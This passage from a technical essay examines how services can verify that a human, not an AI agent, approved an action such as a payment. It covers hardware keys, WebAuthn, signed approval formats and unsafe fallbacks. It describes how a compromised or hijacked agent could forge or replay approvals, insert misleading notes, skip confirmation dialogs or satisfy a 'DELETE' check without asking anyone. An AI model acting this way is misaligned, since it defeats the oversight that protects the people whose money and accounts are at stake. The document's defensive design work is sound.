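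Whether a device can support the strong version or only the weak one depends on how it manages each key. For example, the owner of a Ledger hardware wallet, a small device made to guard cryptocurrency, normally holds a recovery phrase from which she can recreate her keys if the device breaks. A key made from that phrase supports only the weak version, because she could enter the phrase into the agent's software. The same wallet can also support the strong version with a key that has no recovery phrase and never leaves its secure chip.

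Only the strong version stops the manager from approving a fraudulent payment and then blaming the agent. She could still approve without reading the request. She could also pass the phone to a colleague, which only a biometric check at every approval could prevent.

A key that nobody can copy may still sign whatever an agent asks it to. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) considers agents that sign software changes and documents for their operators, using keys held in secure hardware. The hardware prevents key theft, but once a signing session is open, it can't tell a request the operator wants from one planted in something the agent read. The paper's design compares each request with a hash of what the operator committed to beforehand, and sends the request to a person if there was no such commitment. For the $4,800 payment, the chip should require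 a fresh gesture before signing each request, and the attestation should state this requirement.

### What a WebAuthn signature contains

Many people already carry a device with a protected key. A passkey is a WebAuthn key pair that belongs to one website. When the user logs in, the passkey's authenticator (a phone, computer or security key) signs a challenge from the site. The current version of WebAuthn, Level 3, became a W3C Recommendation in 2026, according to the blog self-issued.

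The signature covers two blocks of data. The browser writes the client data, and the authenticator writes the authenticator data:

signature = Sign(*sk*, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The symbol ‖ means that one block follows the other, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The parts that matter most for an approval are these:

| Part | Who fills it in | What it tells the service |
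|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The service chooses it and the browser copies it | The signature answers this request and not an older one |
| Origin | The browser | The address of the site whose page asked for the signature |
| User presence | The authenticator | Someone made a gesture, such as a touch |
| User verification | The authenticator | The device checked a PIN or a biometric |
| Backup flags | The authenticator | Whether the passkey can be copied to other devices, and whether it has been |

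The service has to request user verification and then check the flag that shows whether it happened. By default, WebAuthn treats user verification as preferred, so a device that can't check a PIN or fingerprint can still return a valid signature. For a payment, the service should reject a signature if the flag isn't set.

The origin protects the manager against imitation websites. According to W3C, only web addresses that belong to the site can use its passkey, so a page on a lookalike address can't obtain a signature for the real one. But the browser writes the origin into the client data, so the protection fails if the agent controls the browser. Breckenridge and colleagues note that formal studies of the technology behind passkeys generally exclude compromised browsers and computers from their guarantees. This is reasonable for logging in, since an attacker who controls the computer can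 use the session once the user logs in, but an approval has to be reliable even on a compromised computer.

The authenticator sets its own flags. The user presence flag is good evidence of a gesture when it comes from a genuine phone or security key, but a program imitating one can set the flag without any gesture. The service therefore needs an attestation at enrolment to identify the kind of authenticator, although most websites don't ask for one when a user creates a passkey.

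### Synced and device-bound passkeys

Apple, Google or a password manager stores an encrypted copy of a synced passkey and installs it on the owner's other phones and computers. A device-bound passkey stays on the authenticator that created it. WebAuthn Level 3 assigns the two backup flags that distinguish these types, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

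A synced passkey has a large advantage for logging in. If the finance manager loses her phone, she can sign in to her account on a new one and keep using her passkey. A device-bound passkey would be lost with the phone, and she would have to prove her identity to every website.

That convenience makes a synced passkey less suitable for approvals. Any device connected to her account may be able to sign, including a laptop on which the accounts agent runs. The laptop is still supposed to ask for her fingerprint or PIN, but that check would run on a computer within the agent's reach. Some password managers also let people share passkeys with colleagues, which is useful for a shared login but makes it harder to tell who gave an approval.

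By the criteria of Breckenridge and colleagues, a synced passkey counts as a key that its owner can copy. It could support the weak version at most, and only with an attestation, which synced passkeys often lack. A service that wants the strong version should refuse any passkey flagged as eligible for backup, and require an attestation from a device known to set the flags accurately.

The company would then have to register a second device for the manager or name a second approver, because otherwise one broken phone could hold up every first payment.

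### A touch does not show what someone approved

A device-bound passkey on a small USB security key satisfies the condition on the link to the service. Its key can't leave the hardware, the manufacturer attests to it, and software can't press the USB key's button. But Breckenridge and colleagues conclude that it supports neither the weak nor the strong version, because the USB key has no screen.

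When the manager touches the key, she knows only what her computer shows her. The page may describe a $40 order while the challenge belongs to the $4,800 payment. Her touch is genuine, the signature is valid, and the service has followed every WebAuthn rule, but she has not approved the $4,800 payment. Putting a hash of the payment in the challenge would tie the signature to the right payment, but she can't read a hash, so she would still depend on the computer to show her what she is approving.

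A trusted display solves this problem. It is a screen that the agent can't use to show a false request or imitate a real one. The manager reads the payment details there and presses the button, and the device signs the text it has just shown. The button press only needs to convey a yes, since the screen shows what the manager is approving.

A trusted keypad can replace the display. If the manager types the supplier and the amount she wants to approve on the device's own keys, the device gets those details directly from her, whatever her computer is showing. This is slower, and people make typing errors, but it suits short messages such as an account number and a sum.

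The Wultra Talisman, a security token that banks and other organisations issue to customers, combines WebAuthn with a screen. The service puts the details of the action in the challenge. The token displays them and signs after the user enters her PIN on its keypad. The payments service could therefore use WebAuthn signatures for approvals if the authenticator could show the user the payment.

Breckenridge and colleagues applied their conditions to a range of devices and methods, including Countersign, their own phone prototype:

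| Device or method | Trusted display | Input that software can't imitate | Key | Version it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman | Yes | Yes | Attested, cannot be extracted | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Attested, cannot be extracted | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with a key from the recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Attested, but the owner can copy it | Weak |
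| Countersign | Yes, if the phone's operating system is intact | Yes | Attested, cannot be extracted | Strong |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Attested, cannot be extracted | Neither |
| Duo push approval with a biometric | Yes | Yes | No attestation that the service can check | Neither |
| World's app | Yes, for actions registered in advance | No | Attested, if the service demands the extra evidence | Neither |
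| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | Shared secret, which the user can copy | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | No | No | None | Neither |

The entries for Ledger describe what the hardware could do, since an approval service would need a purpose-built app. The classification is also strict about evidence. Duo sells an app that sends login and approval requests to a user's phone. The app's code isn't public, so Breckenridge and colleagues had to assume that it signs what it displays. They accept that a service could get strong assurance on Android phones if it trusted Duo to check the keys, show the right text and report honestly. But the service would receive a status of "allow" from Duo, with no proof to show an auditor.

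Duo's statement that the manager approved may be enough for some services. Companies rely on outside providers for many security decisions, and the payments service might prefer a contract with Duo to running its own system. In a dispute, however, the service could produce Duo's statement but not the manager's signature on the payment.

### Countersign, an approval app for ordinary phones

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that the strong version doesn't require special hardware. It is an app for Android phones and iPhones with a server component for the service. Its core takes about 800 lines of code on the server and 150 in each app, so the amount of programming is unlikely to deter a company from building something similar.

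The app shows the request as text, asks for a biometric such as a fingerprint, and signs exactly the text it displayed. On Android, the app prevents other apps from drawing over its window and checks that nothing is covering it when the person approves. On iPhones, the operating system doesn't let one app draw over another. The agent may still be able to read the screen through the phone's accessibility features, but that does no harm in this design, which relies on the agent being unable to forge the approval.

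The app asks for a biometric because software can operate a touchscreen. Accessibility features that let disabled people control a phone by other means also let a program tap buttons. A fingerprint sensor sends its reading to the secure hardware, so an agent on the phone can't supply the reading. A service would have to offer people who can't use the sensor another device with an equally trustworthy input, such as a token with physical buttons.

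Android and iPhones give the service different evidence:

| What the service wants to know | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the genuine app? | Google's signed verdict | Apple's signed attestation |
| Is the operating system unmodified? | Google's verdict covers it | No evidence |
| Is the key in secure hardware? | The key's certificate confirms it | Apple attests to one key, which then vouches for the key that signs approvals |
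| Does every signature need a biometric? | The hardware enforces it and the certificate reports it | The genuine app says so |

On an iPhone, the service has to assume that nobody has modified the operating system, because a modified system could undermine the app's display and its claim about biometrics. Breckenridge and colleagues classify Countersign as strong on both iPhone and Android, which is hard to reconcile with their rule that a link is insecure when the service has no evidence for it. The evidence they describe supports the label better for the Android version.

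In the Android version, the secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched but not what the screen was showing at the time, so the connection between the two depends on the app and the operating system. The service asks Google for a new verdict with each approval, but the phone verifies its system software only when it starts up. If someone compromised the core of the operating system after that, the verdict would not reveal it until the next restart. On an iPhone, the period in which such a compromise would go undetected starts on the day of enrolment.

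The service also depends on Apple and Google to issue these statements. If their servers are unavailable, nobody can enrol a new phone. The service depends less on the maker of a hardware wallet, because the maker certifies the device once, before sale.

### A safer display that Google withdrew

Android once had a feature, Android Protected Confirmation, that tied a person's approval to what the screen showed. The trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system, drew the approval prompt and then signed the message together with a hash of what it had displayed. Even an agent in full control of Android could not have changed the text after it was displayed and before it was signed.

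Google has since deprecated the feature. Breckenridge and colleagues, citing its documentation, give low adoption and high maintenance costs as the reasons. The low adoption is understandable if app makers expected most users to have an uncompromised phone and needed only to confirm logins. A service that has to protect approvals from software on the user's own devices has more need for the feature.

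Breckenridge and colleagues ask phone makers for an isolated confirmation screen of this kind, and for evidence that a key requires a biometric at every use. Android already supplies the evidence but lacks the screen, and iPhones lack both. Until phones offer both, a service that doesn't want to rely on the phone's operating system has to give its approvers a separate device with its own display.

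### A design for the $4,800 payment

URL mode and a trusted device can work together without changing MCP. The payments service would enrol the finance manager's phone in advance, after the company had confirmed that she may approve first payments. When the purchasing agent requested the payment to Harrow, the service would reply with a URL-mode request and send the details to her phone.

The web page would only show that the payment was waiting for approval on a registered phone. It would have no "approve" button, so an agent that opened the page could not approve the payment there. The client would return "accept" and repeat its call, and the service would check its own records for a valid signature for this payment. If it found one, it would release the money. Otherwise it would return another request for input.

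This design would give the service good evidence that a human acted on this exact request and did so recently. The enrolment record would connect the approval to the manager if the phone accepts only her fingerprint. Her authority would still depend on the company's list of approvers, and the service could do little to help her understand the request beyond writing a clear message for a small screen.

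The most likely weak point is the fallback for when the phone isn't available. Authenticator apps often fall back on a text message, a saved code or a backup copy of the key. Breckenridge and colleagues consider this acceptable for logging in, where the main concern is to let the right person back into her account, but not for approvals that an agent must be unable to give. If the payments service accepted an emailed code whenever the phone failed to respond, approvals would be no more secure than the email account. Countersign doesn't yet have a recovery method. A secure one would make the manager repeat the enrolment, with the same checks on who she is and which device holds the new key.

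## What does a signed human response contain, and how is it checked?

A signature from the finance manager's phone proves little unless the signed text identifies the payment. If she signed only the word "yes", the purchasing agent could attach her genuine signature to any payment. Action binding prevents this by making the signature cover one exact action, so the approval fails verification if anyone presents it for a different one.

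Schrock's draft on EP receipts specifies each field of such a signed answer. In the August 2026 version, the manager's phone signs a request that contains a hash of the data describing the $4,800 payment.

### Writing the payment as data

The draft calls the description of the payment an Action Object. For the Harrow payment, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "payment.release",
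  "target": { "system": "payments.example", "resource": "payment/5127" },
  "parameters": {
    "amount": "4800.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "payee": "Harrow Office Supply",
    "payee_account": "20417733"
  },
  "initiator": "ep:entity:purchasing-agent",
  "policy_id": "ep:policy:first-payments@v3",
  "requested_at": "2026-10-07T14:02:11Z"
}
```

The amount is text because the draft's rules reject numbers with a fractional part. "4800" and "4800.00" are the same sum but different strings, so they give different hashes. The payments service can avoid such mismatches by writing the object itself and keeping a copy.

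Two programs can also write the same object with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and either difference would change the hash. The draft therefore uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a set of rules that sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write each value. It turns the Harrow payment into a single line:

```json
{"action_type":"payment.release","ep_version":"1.0","initiator":"ep:entity:purchasing-agent","parameters":{"amount":"4800.00","currency":"USD","payee":"Harrow Office Supply","payee_account":"20417733"},"policy_id":"ep:policy:first-payments@v3","requested_at":"2026-10-07T14:02:11Z","target":{"resource":"payment/5127","system":"payments.example"}}
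```

The hash of this line identifies the payment:

*h*₁ = SHA-256(canonical action)

Poorly designed rules for this step would let two different payments have the same hash. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) proposes a more compact signed approval that joins names and values with "=" and "&". If a supplier registered under the name "Harrow&reference=7", a payment to it could produce the same text as a payment to "Harrow" with the reference 7, and an approval of one would then be valid for the other. OASNT prevents this by putting a backslash before any such symbol inside a value. A similar trick in JSON is to include the field "amount" twice, since one program may read the first value and another the last. Schrock requires verifiers to reject objects with repeated names.

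A company may not want a supplier's account number in a record that it will keep for years and show to outsiders. The draft allows a salted hash instead (a hash of the number together with some random data), provided that the payments service can recompute it. The signature still covers the account, but the manager can't recognise an account number from its hash, so she can check the supplier's name but not where the money is going.

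### What the manager signs

The hash *h*₁ goes into an "authorization context", which sets out who should approve the payment, for which service and by when:

```json
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "context_type": "ep.signoff.v1",
  "action_hash": "sha256:(h1)",
  "policy_id": "ep:policy:first-payments@v3",
  "policy_hash": "sha256:(hash of that policy)",
  "initiator": "ep:entity:purchasing-agent",
  "authorization_instance": "b64u:(random value for this attempt)",
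  "audience": "https://payments.example",
  "approver": "ep:approver:finance-manager",
  "approver_index": 1,
  "required_approvals": 1,
  "nonce": "b64u:(random value for this signature)",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T14:02:12Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T14:17:12Z"
}
```

The context goes through the same canonical form and a second hash:

*h*₂ = SHA-256(canonical context)

The manager's phone shows her the payment and signs *h*₂ once she agrees. If she uses a passkey, *h*₂ is the WebAuthn challenge, and the service must also check that the phone verified her PIN or fingerprint. The hash *h*₁ depends on everything in the payment, and *h*₂ depends on everything in the context, including *h*₁. If somebody changes one digit of the amount, both hashes change and the signature no longer matches *h*₂.

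Each field in the context prevents a particular misuse:

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Action hash | The agent could use her signature for any payment |
| Audience | The agent could take an approval meant for this payments service to another one |
| Approver | The service would not know whose key to check |
| Initiator | The service could not check that whoever requested the payment isn't also approving it |
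| Nonce | The service could not distinguish a new approval of the same payment from a saved copy |
| Authorization instance | The agent could combine signatures from separate attempts |
| Policy hash | An approval given under an old rule could count under a stricter rule with the same name |
| Expiry time | The agent could hold the approval until the facts had changed |

The authorization instance matters when a payment needs more than one approver. Suppose the company required both the manager and the treasurer to approve. At 14:02 the manager signs and the treasurer refuses. At 14:08 the company tries again with the same Action Object, and this time the treasurer signs and the manager refuses. Both signatures are genuine, cover the same payment and are less than fifteen minutes old, so the purchasing agent could present them as a joint approval, even though the two never approved the payment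 in the same attempt. Using a different random value as the authorization instance for each attempt lets the payments service detect this. The service, or a component it trusts, has to choose that value, because whoever assembles the approvals could otherwise use the same one twice.

The draft's example context recently gained an audience field, in version 11. Version 10 mentioned an audience in its abstract but left it out of the example, so developers who built from that example would have produced approvals that didn't identify the service they were for.

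The context can also include the agent's reason for asking. The agent picks one of six triggers, such as "novelty" for a supplier it has never dealt with, and may add a note of up to 280 characters. The manager's signature covers the note, so an auditor can later see what the agent told her. But a hijacked agent could write "urgent, the chief executive has already agreed". Schrock therefore requires the phone to show the note as plain text, labelled as an unverified claim and separate from the payment details, and forbids services from relaxing any check because of the note.

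### The way back through two agents

The phone's answer is a "signoff", which consists of *h*₂, the signature, the identifier and type of the key, the time of signing and the WebAuthn data. The signing time is not part of the context, so the signature doesn't cover it and the service has to rely on its own clock.

The signoff, the context and the Action Object travel together in an "authorization bundle". MCP has no standard field for one, but the payments service could add a text field called `approval` to its form. The purchasing agent's second call would then contain this:

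```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "release_payment": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": {
        "release": true,
        "approval": "(the authorization bundle, as text)"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The purchasing agent still writes "accept" and `true`, but the service no longer treats them as evidence. Instead, it checks the bundle, which the agents can carry but can't produce. If either agent edits the amount, the hashes stop matching. If it substitutes last month's approval, the random values are wrong. If it writes a new approval, it has no key to sign it with.

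Either agent can still drop the bundle, so a missing approval doesn't count as a refusal. Under the draft, the phone also signs refusals, and a refusal ends the attempt. An agent that received a refusal could withhold it but couldn't turn it into an approval. It could also start a new attempt and catch her at a busier moment, so the service should limit how often it accepts requests for a payment she has refused.

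### The service's checks, in order

Schrock lists eleven checks for a service to make before it acts. For the Harrow payment, they are:

1. Read the bundle strictly. Reject it if any field is missing, repeated or unknown.
2. Recompute *h*₁ from the Action Object.
3. Recompute *h*₂ from the context. If there are several contexts, require all of them to name the same action, policy, audience and attempt.
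4. Compare the authorization instance with the value that the service registered for this attempt.
5. Check the signature against the manager's registered key, and check that the key was valid and that the phone verified her.
6. Check that the approvers are those whom the current policy selects, that there are enough of them, and that the initiator isn't among them.
7. Check that the service's own clock is between the issue and expiry times.
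8. Compare the audience with the service's own address.
9. If the policy requires it, obtain current evidence that nobody has revoked the key, that the screen showed the right text, or that the manager's delegated authority still stands.
10. If the context refers to a permission from another system, verify that permission by that system's own rules.
11. Apply the service's current policy and compare its hash with the one that the manager signed.

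The result is "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". It is "indeterminate" when the service can't complete a check, for example because the list of revoked keys is unavailable, and the service may not treat this as a pass. "Satisfied" means only that the evidence passed the checks. The service still decides whether to pay, and it could refuse because Harrow's account number belongs to a known fraudster.

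The eleven steps only imply that the service must compare the action in the bundle with the one it is about to perform. The bundle contains its own copy of the action, so a service that skips this comparison could find every hash consistent and then make a different payment. The check on the authorization instance catches this only if the service recorded which payment the attempt was for. The draft's required test cases do include an approval of one action presented for another. Thallapelly explicitly requires an OASNT verifier to compute the hash from its own record of what it is about to do, never from anything that arrived with the approval.

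Matching hashes don't show that the details are still true. Thallapelly warns about actions that include facts that may change, such as an account balance. If the Harrow request had listed a remaining budget of $9,000 and other purchases had since used most of it, every hash would still match. The service has to check such facts again before it pays.

Under Schrock's draft, the checks are strongest when the system that moves the money runs them, because nobody else can then bypass them. If the purchasing agent's vendor ran the checks in its own software, they would catch the agent's mistakes, but the vendor could switch them off. A third arrangement only records approvals for auditors and doesn't block any purchases.

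Schrock (2026), in *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a machine-readable reply to an agent whose bundle fails. The reply lists the missing or outdated evidence and is tied to the exact action, so the purchasing agent could go back to the manager and ask for that evidence.

### One approval, one payment

Anybody who holds an approval can copy it exactly. Suppose the purchasing agent sends the same bundle twice at the same moment, and two of the service's machines receive one copy each. Each machine verifies the signature, checks that the authorization instance is still unused, and pays, so Harrow receives $9,600 in total.

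To prevent this, the lookup and the update have to be a single operation. Each machine sends the shared database a request to mark the instance "used" only if it is still "unused", and pays only if the change succeeds. One machine succeeds and the other reports a replay.

The service should record an approval's random value only after all the other checks have passed. Thallapelly describes how an attacker could exploit a service that records it earlier. The attacker sees an approval in transit, alters one character and submits the altered copy. The copy fails the signature check, but the service has already recorded the random value, so it rejects the genuine approval as a replay.

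Cryptography inside the bundle cannot show whether the bundle has been used before, because a second copy is identical to the first. Only the service's live record can show that, and only for services that share the record. If the company used two payment processors with separate databases, an approval already used at one would still appear unused at the other. The audience field would prevent the second processor from accepting it, provided that the processors had different addresses.

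After the payment, the approval system produces a longer record, the "trust receipt", for auditors. It adds an entry showing that the service used the approval and a proof that the receipt is in a public log. The log is a Merkle tree, which hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one root hash remains. In a log of 90,210 entries, the size in Schrock's example, about 17 hashes connect a receipt to the root. An auditor who has the log's public key and the company's list of approvers can check the whole receipt offline, even if the approval system has shut down.

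This offline check confirms that the manager's registered key signed this payment and that the log accepted the receipt. It can't show that her key is still valid or that no other service used the same approval. The auditor would also need a log entry or timestamp from before any theft of the key to rule out a backdated receipt.

### What a display hash adds

Everything so far connects the signature to the Action Object, but not to what the manager read on her screen. The draft requires her phone to generate the screen from the Action Object and not from a separate description, but a service can't confirm afterwards that the phone did so. Schrock credits Thallapelly with pointing this out, and the draft now includes an optional `display_hash`, a hash of the text that the phone was meant to show.

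OASNT makes the display hash compulsory and defines the text exactly. For the Harrow payment it would be:

```text
payment.release
amount: 4800.00
currency: USD
payee: Harrow Office Supply
payee_account: 20417733
```

An OASNT approval contains a hash of the action and a separate hash of the text shown to the person approving it. One of Thallapelly's test cases pairs the correct action hash with a hash of different text, and the verifier must reject it. This check catches a system in which the manager read about a $40 order, but other software substituted the hash of the $4,800 payment before the phone signed.

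The display hash doesn't prove that the phone showed the manager the correct text. That text follows from the action by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the action can compute the correct hash without displaying anything. A compromised app could show the manager $40 and sign both correct hashes for $4,800. Thallapelly accepts that the display hash is meaningful only if the same trusted software draws the screen and signs the response.

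OASNT has two further signals about the phone. The first is the phone's report on whether its own software is "clean", "compromised" or "unknown", though a fully compromised phone can report that it is clean. The second is a level of assurance. At the highest level, the phone's maker vouches for the display. A phone can claim any level, so the service records the best level the phone's hardware could support when it enrolled, and uses the lower of the claimed and recorded levels.

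For payments above a threshold that the company sets, Schrock also requires the amount and the supplier's details to appear on a second display that the approval system's operator didn't produce. The payments service could, for example, send them to the manager's phone over a separate channel. An attacker would then have to falsify both displays.

### A precedent in payment law

European banks already bind approvals to specific payments, which Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which OASNT lists as a reference, calls "dynamic linking". When a customer makes an online payment that requires strong authentication, the bank or other payment provider must tell her the amount and the payee. Her authentication produces a code specific to both. The provider may accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee, so changing either makes the code invalid. The customer usually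 sees a message in her bank's app that names the shop and the amount and asks for her fingerprint.

The rule has applied since September 2019, so action binding is practical for ordinary people making everyday payments. The banks' task is easier than the payments service's, though. A bank enrols its own customer, sends the request to its own app and checks the code itself, so nobody else needs a way to verify the approval. Action binding also doesn't protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because she sees the correct amount and the fraudster's account and still approves the payment.

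### Whose signature does the service trust?

In the EP and OASNT designs, the manager's device signs the answer. In other proposals an intermediary signs it, which is easier to deploy but changes what the payments service has to trust.

Twilio's *Introducing A2H* (2026) presents an open protocol for messages from agents to people. Twilio sells messaging services to developers, and its protocol lets an agent send one request to a gateway, which then chooses how to reach the person, for example by text message, email or WhatsApp. An agent can inform somebody, collect data, request an authorisation, escalate to human support or report a result. Without some of its identifiers, an authorisation request for the Harrow payment might look like this:

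```json
{
  "a2h_version": "1.0",
  "type": "AUTHORIZE",
  "agent_id": "did:web:purchasing-agent.example",
  "principal_id": "did:example:finance-manager",
  "channel": {
    "type": "sms",
    "render": {
      "title": "Approve payment",
      "body": "Release $4,800 to Harrow Office Supply?"
    }
  },
  "authorize": {
    "action": "release_payment",
    "assurance": "passkey.webauthn.v1",
    "ttl_sec": 300
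  }
}
```

The $4,800 price appears only in the sentence the person reads, as the $450 flight price does in Twilio's own example. The machine-readable action is just "release_payment". The signatures therefore tie the approval to $4,800 only if they cover that sentence, and the announcement doesn't specify which parts of the request they cover. The payments service would have to settle that before relying on the protocol.

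In Twilio's demonstration, the person opens a link and approves with a passkey, and the gateway returns a signed response with evidence attached. AltexSoft, a technology consultancy, describes the evidence as a signed package that combines the agent's request, the person's answer and the proof of authentication. If the payments service has the manager's public key and can work out what her passkey should have signed, it can check the passkey signature itself and relies on the gateway only to deliver the response. If it can check only the gateway's signature, it has to trust the gateway's report that she approved.

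The demonstration runs the gateway on the developer's own computer, which is convenient for testing. In production, if the purchasing agent's vendor ran the gateway, it could sign whatever answer it wanted, so the payments service would have to accept only gateways it had chosen. The payments service should also check which method the manager used. In Twilio's example, the request specifies a passkey, but the text message invites her to reply "YES", and software with access to her messages could send that reply.

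*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) sends the person's answer to the service without passing it through the agent. When the purchasing agent requested the payment, the payments service would return three web addresses: one where the manager confirms, one that identifies the transaction and one where the agent can later collect the result. The manager would log in to a "confirmation server", which would fetch a signed description of the payment from the payments service, show it to her and ask her to accept or reject it. If she accepted, the confirmation server would add its own signature and return the description to the payments service. The agent handles only the addresses, so a language model's mistake can't change what the manager sees or what the service receives.

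The manager herself signs nothing. CHEQ's stated requirements include cryptographic assurance that a human approves the action, but the protocol relies on her login and doesn't try to verify that the user is human. An agent that controlled her logged-in browser could therefore press "accept" for her, which is also a weakness of MCP's URL mode. The two are especially similar when the payments service acts as its own confirmation server.

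The EP draft requires a receipt to be labelled when the operator, the company that runs the approval system, signs on the manager's behalf. Services should treat such a receipt as the operator's claim, not as her signature. If she signs with her own key instead, services have to trust the list of registered keys, because an operator that controlled the list could register its own key under her name. Schrock therefore requires the accounts department's company to sign the list or, if the operator runs it, an administrator or a group of existing approvers to countersign each new entry.

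### Drafts, versions and outside tests

None of these proposals is an adopted standard. Anybody can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many internet standards, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The EP and OASNT drafts are marked "Standards Track" because their authors want them to become standards. The IETF lists Schrock's draft as an individual document that no publication stream has taken up. Its listing for CHEQ, the draft by Rosenberg and colleagues, shows that CHEQ expired in April 2026 after a single version under its current name, with its signature format still undecided.

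*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes another new protocol, in which the agent signs a statement of what it intends to do and one or more people return signed approvals. (This is not the phone app Countersign.) Several people have arrived at similar designs, which suggests that the need is real, but a service that adopted one now couldn't expect other companies' agents to understand it.

The EP draft describes its own testing in the most detail. Its three reference verifiers are written in different programming languages but share one repository, so their agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation. A separately written Rust verifier passed 164 published test cases in July 2026, but those cases don't cover the current version. The eleven-step check has only one implementation, written by the project itself, with 27 test cases. Schrock also reports mathematical models of the approval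 process that rule out replay and self-approval under certain assumptions, including that WebAuthn and the log work correctly. The reference software still lacks three required features, including the safeguard against an operator that controls the list of keys.

| Proposal | Who signs the answer | What ties it to the exact action | Standing in October 2026 | Published testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
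| EP receipts | The approver's own key | A hash of the action; a display hash is optional | Individual Internet-Draft, version 12, August 2026 | The author's verifiers, and one outside verifier on older test cases |
| OASNT | The approver's device | A hash of the action and a hash of the displayed text | Individual Internet-Draft, version 02, August 2026 | Worked values and refusals that a developer can reproduce |
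| A2H | The gateway, with passkey evidence attached | Depends on which parts of the request the signatures cover | Vendor specification, version 1.0, February 2026 | Twilio's demonstration |
| CHEQ | The confirmation server, after a login | A signed description of the operation and its inputs | Individual Internet-Draft, expired April 2026 | None possible for the signatures until the draft defines them |

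## What should happen when no person is available?

Suppose the payments service requires signed approvals, and the purchasing agent requests the Harrow payment at 11 p.m., when the finance manager is on a flight with her phone off. The service can wait for her signature, refuse the payment, apply a default, or accept her agent's answer under authority she gave earlier.

Waiting leaves the decision to her, but Harrow may sell the equipment to somebody else. A refusal at least lets the agent look for a supplier the company already uses. A default of "yes" or an answer from the agent would complete the purchase tonight, but nobody would have looked at the supplier before the company paid. If the company has named a deputy, the service should ask him first.

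### Late, corrected and missing replies

With MCP's multi round-trip requests, a service can wait for an answer without keeping a call open. But people reply late, reply twice, change their minds or pass the question to a colleague. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) proposes rules for these cases. This Internet-Draft from August 2026 is a deliberately incomplete design note. It adds rules to existing protocols such as A2A and MCP and doesn't define a new message format.

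Under the draft, neither a slow reply nor a timeout counts as a failure. A waiting action keeps its condition for resuming, even if the system restarts. When a timer runs out, the system may check the condition again, but the timer can't satisfy it. If the condition is the manager's approval, the payment is still neither approved nor refused after nine hours without a reply.

Each question and reply is a separate, permanent record. Suppose the manager lands at 8 a.m. and replies "yes", then writes ten minutes later, "not until I've seen the invoice". The later message is recorded as a correction that points to her "yes". If the service paid during those ten minutes, the correction can't undo the payment. She can mark a reply as final, but this records only her intention and doesn't close the question.

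The manager can also delegate the decision to her deputy, who may accept or decline it. She remains responsible either way. A separate authorization service has to confirm that the deputy's authority falls within hers.

A payment can also go through even though the request times out. If the connection fails just after the manager approves, the purchasing agent may not receive confirmation that Harrow was paid. Okutomi requires the caller to check whether the payment went through before retrying, since a retry could pay Harrow twice.

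The draft doesn't say how long a service should wait for a person to answer. On 18 August, the draft's public code could record questions and replies, but the part that connects them to running actions existed only in development.

### Fallbacks at AWS and Okta

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a gateway that forwards elicitations to clients that have declared support for them. For other clients, AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* advises server developers to provide a fallback, "such as using default values or skipping the operation".

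When the server needs a confirmation, skipping the operation leaves everything as it was, while using a default may carry it out. In AWS's sample code, the server sends the prompt "Confirm this action?" If the request fails, the code logs a warning and calls `default_action()`, which the developer has to write. The sample catches every type of error, so the default would run if the connection dropped as well as if the client couldn't show forms.

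Okta's open-source MCP server lets agents manage a company's user accounts and applications. Okta (2026) announced in March that critical operations, such as deleting applications or deactivating users, now required explicit confirmation. If a client did not support elicitation, the server would return data for the language model "to handle confirmation".

The project's automated tests describe a less consistent arrangement:

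| Operation | What happens if the client can't show the question |
|---|---|
| Delete an application | The server tells the model to call a separate confirmation tool |
| Deactivate an application | The operation goes ahead |
| Deactivate a user | The operation goes ahead |
| Delete a deactivated user | The operation goes ahead |

Okta may have changed this behaviour since it wrote those tests. In the tested version, the operations share a function with a switch called `auto_confirm_on_fallback`, which is off by default. With the switch on, the function treats missing support, or any error during the request, as a confirmation, and returns `confirmed` as true and `used_elicitation` as false. A log that keeps both values is accurate, but one that kept only `confirmed` would suggest that somebody had agreed.

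The switch is for compatibility. According to comments in Okta's tests, deactivating or deleting a user needed no confirmation before elicitation existed, so older clients can carry on as they did. The odd result is that a client with no dialog deletes the account, even though a user who closes the dialog stops the deletion. An agent could therefore avoid the question by not declaring that it supports elicitation.

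In Okta's tests, the confirmation tool for deleting an application checks only that the caller has supplied the word "DELETE", so a model can pass the check without asking the user.

These fallbacks matter most when a job runs unattended, and Okta recommends a login without a browser for such jobs. According to Okta's *How do I deactivate and delete a user*, an administrator can't restore a deleted user account. With the tested fallbacks, two tool calls could deactivate an account and then permanently delete it without anyone being asked.

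### When silence becomes consent

A default is harmless if the choice matters little and somebody can easily correct it later. A date format usually qualifies if the tool reports which format it used. A database region may not, because a contract or law may restrict where the company keeps its data.

For a confirmation request, the developer can compare the default result with the result of a refusal. If silence has the same result as "yes", and a person might reasonably have said "no", the default treats silence as consent.

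| Question | Reasonable fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which date format should the report use? | The usual format, stated in the result | Anyone can change it later |
| Which region should hold the database? | The company's usual region, if it has set one | Moving the data later is expensive |
| Delete this user account? | Keep the account | Nobody can restore it |
| Pay this new supplier? | Don't pay yet | The payment may be hard to recover |
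| Lock an account that may be under attack? | Whatever the company agreed in advance | Both locking it and leaving it open can do harm |

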